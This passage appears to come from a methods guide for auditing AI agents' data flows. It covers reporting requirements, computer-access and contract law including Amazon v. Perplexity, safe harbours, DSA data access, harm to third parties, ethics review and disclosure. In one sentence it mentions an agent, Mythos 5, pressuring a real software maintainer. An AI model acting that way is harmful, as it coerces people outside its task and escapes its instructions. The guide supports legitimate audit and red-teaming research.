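- the list from which she drew the tools, its date, and the exact version of each tool she tested
- the unit, the population and the behaviour she counted, including how many runs with a leak make a tool "leaking"
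- the size of each group, the number she drew from it and how, and the source of any figures on use
- every prompt, invented user and marker value, and the rule that assigned them to runs
- the language, country, type of network, account age and subscription tier for each run
- the agent, model and browser, with versions where she could find them, and the date of each run
- the state of the browser profile at the start, whether the browser had a visible window, and any disguise
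- the observation point, the recording software, and the share of connections she could not decrypt
- the number of runs per tool, the result of each, and how much identical runs differed
- the number of tools and runs that failed, the reasons, and the bounds that follow from them
- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and how many labelled cases each estimate rests on
- the raw, weighted and corrected rates, with their formulas and intervals
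- the code, the known limitations, and as much of the recorded data as she can release without exposing anyone

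## Legal limits, harm to others and reporting the findings

An audit of 400 tools with ten runs each uses accounts whose terms may forbid scripted use, and it sends agents to websites whose owners haven't agreed to take part. Before the first run, the auditor has to check her account terms, computer-access law, data protection law and the rights of the website owners. She will usually lose an account if she breaches its terms, but illegal access can be a crime.

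### Accounts, contracts and reverse engineering

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid reverse engineering, automated extraction of outputs and attempts to get around usage limits. Many services also require accurate account details, which an invented user doesn't have. A company will most likely respond to a breach by closing the account, but it can also sue. In 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ, a company that analysed LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using contractors who created fake accounts. hiQ had won earlier rulings on computer-access law, but they did not protect it from the contract claim.

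An auditor can often register an account in her own name and put the invented user's details only in the prompt, the calendar and the saved address. This avoids a false registration but makes it easier for the provider to recognise her as a researcher. Getting the provider's written permission has the same drawback.

The rules on reverse engineering are more permissive in the European Union. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract cannot take this right away. The right probably covers recording what an agent sends from one's own laptop, but it is harder to apply to software that runs only on the provider's server.

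The United States has no equivalent general right, and its copyright law forbids breaking technical locks on software unless an exemption applies. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions, renewed the exemption for good-faith security research but rejected a proposed one for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. An auditor who only records traffic rarely has to break a lock, but modifying an app to accept her proxy's certificate might count as breaking one.

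### When unwelcome access becomes illegal access

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond the access authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to access a database does not violate the CFAA merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then ruled for hiQ again because the public parts of a website have no limits on access.

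*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to auditing. Researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

EU countries set their own criminal laws within limits from a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. The directive requires them to criminalise intentional access without right that gets past a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble adds that a breach of terms of service alone should not be grounds for prosecution. In both places, an auditor who opens public pages or her own account faces much less legal risk than one who gets around a login or a technical block.

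### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important recent case concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop inside its users' Amazon accounts. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and the assistant's user agent string did not identify it to Amazon.

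In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) gave two main reasons for its objection. It argued that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. It also argued that Perplexity put customers' data at risk. Perplexity's terms, it said, allowed the company to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and a hidden agent made security risks harder to manage. Amazon sells its own AI agents, so it also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

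Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and a district court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges decided only the first point, access. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly and the law applies to persons, whereas the assistant is a tool.

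The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one security risk in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

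The appeals court refused on 10 September to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, and showing its users a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the store's conditions of use.

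### What the ruling means for an auditor

The ruling gives researchers only limited protection. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, then in an audit the auditor is the one accessing it. Eric Goldman, in comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The judges did not decide whether the users had authorisation, and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

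In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to send messages through users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The judges in the Perplexity case distinguished that decision but did not overrule it, so it is still precedent. An auditor who receives such a letter, or perhaps even sees the notice Amazon shows to Muse users, is therefore in a worse position than one who has only ignored a clause in the general terms, and she should stop and get legal advice.

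The judges' reasoning may also not apply to cloud agents. When ChatGPT Agent or Director opens a shop's page, the provider's server requests it, which Perplexity's servers did not do. The judges expressly left open whether a company with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing the site. They ruled only on a preliminary injunction and the facts before them, and their decision binds only courts in the western states.

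### Promises not to sue

Companies have real reasons to restrict outside tests. They often cannot tell an auditor's thousands of scripted prompts from an attempt to copy a model, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Tests can also slow a service or expose other customers' data. Researchers reply that companies that can choose who tests their products can keep out critics. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and two civil liberties groups warned the court that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

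Some AI companies promise in their vulnerability disclosure policies not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow certain rules. These promises usually concern security flaws, but a chatbot that sends conversation titles to an advertising company may be working as its developer intended. An auditor should therefore check whether the promise covers privacy research before relying on it. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy similarly tells prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but it does not stop a company from suing.

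Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They want AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. The promise not to suspend accounts is important in practice because a company can close an account without going to court. For audits of agents, both promises together would still be incomplete, because the agent's provider can waive only its own claims, not those of a shop that the agent visits.

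### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask the company directly for publicly accessible data. For internal data, a national regulator must vet them before submitting the request on their behalf.

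Under European Commission guidance (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Independent auditors and journalists without such an affiliation therefore cannot use the second route.

The right gives researchers some protection against restrictive terms of service. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

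ChatGPT is the only standalone AI service this access covers. On 31 August 2026 it became the first such service under the Commission's direct supervision (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), so researchers could not yet rely on the right of access in early December. AI features inside designated services such as Google Search are probably covered as parts of those services.

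It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Before the decision, Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* noted that OpenAI's user figures concerned only the search feature. The Next Web pointed out afterwards that the scope of OpenAI's duties would remain uncertain until the Commission published the full text. A narrow reading could exclude the agent that books restaurants.

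Public data would help little with an audit of data flows, because conversations are mostly private. The vetted route could be much more useful. The systemic risks in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights, such as the protection of personal data, so a researcher could plausibly ask which companies receive user data from OpenAI's servers. A proxy on a laptop can't observe those transfers. OpenAI could ask the regulator to narrow the request to protect trade secrets or security.

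### Harm to people outside the audit

Suppose the auditor gives ten agents the same prompt to book a table for Saturday night. All ten may choose the same small restaurant, which then turns away real guests to hold tables that nobody will use. Cancelling afterwards only partly repairs the damage. The auditor should stop live runs before the final click and study the booking form on a test site, where no order or message reaches anyone.

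Instructions to the agent are not enough to guarantee this, as Mythos 5 showed when it pressured a real software maintainer. The auditor needs a technical barrier, such as a proxy rule that blocks the request that would complete the booking, or a payment card with no money on it.

Invented details can belong to a real person. A made-up phone number may reach a stranger, so the auditor should use a number she controls or one from a range reserved for fiction, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in American area codes. For e-mail, she can use addresses on her own domain.

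A few hundred visits will hardly affect a large website, but they might affect a small shop on a cheap server. The auditor can spread out her runs, cap the visits to each site and give site owners a way to reach her. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a study by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) of whether shops are ready for agents, has stricter rules. Its automated visitors identify themselves, link to their operator and record every barrier without trying to get past it. In another setup, an AI assistant in a person's own browser needs that person's approval for each step and never logs in, fills a cart or pays.

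This restraint limits what an audit can observe. Both kinds of declared visitor failed to read the homepage at 105 of 555 merchants' sites (18.9%), and at 43% of the 35 travel sites. An audit of travel agents under the same rules would lose a large part of its sample and never observe what an agent sends at checkout. For most audits, a reasonable compromise is to follow these rules on live sites and study checkout on test sites.

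### Personal data and ethics review

Recordings often contain personal data that the auditor didn't want, such as forum members' names on a page the agent opens or other people's appointments in a volunteer's calendar. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such data even if the auditor collected them by accident. She needs a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest or a university's public task, and may keep only what the research requires. The GDPR relaxes some duties for research if the auditor adds safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. An invented user has no data protection rights, which is another reason to use one.

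The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most state privacy laws apply to businesses above a certain size. Federal law generally lets people record communications they are party to, but California and some other states require everyone's consent to record confidential conversations. These consent rules matter if the agent telephones a restaurant.

American universities with federal funding need ethics review for research on human subjects, meaning living people whom the researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. A run with an invented user on a test site usually involves no such person. The 56 students on the *FP-Agent* site count, and an employee who answers an agent's fake enquiry may count too. In the EU, universities, funders and national rules determine when review is necessary. An auditor without an ethics board should ask an outside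 one for advice before any run that may reach people who have not consented.

### Telling companies and regulators

Ukani and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all eight browser agents at least 90 days before publication and, where they could, worked with them on fixes. They presented 13 vulnerabilities. Some teams replied that they did not consider the issues a concern, while others gave them the second-highest priority.

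Security researchers use such notice periods because publication can help attackers before a fix exists. That reason applies to an agent that types credit card numbers into any shopping site that requests them. It applies less to a chatbot that sends conversation titles to an advertising company, because outsiders gain little from reading about the transfer. Users also remain exposed while the auditor waits, so a shorter period seems justified in that case, long enough for the company to correct mistakes. The auditor should make her dated recordings before she gives notice, because the company may change the product as soon as it hears from her.

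An auditor can also take her findings to a regulator. Rijo reports that the IMDEA team took its findings about nine chatbots to data protection authorities, and that by early October 2026 Spain's authority had asked for a review at EU level. The request does not mean that any company broke the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads a cross-border case, and for several large technology companies that country is Ireland. The lead authority can order a company to hand over information, including evidence of what happened to the data after it left the user's device.
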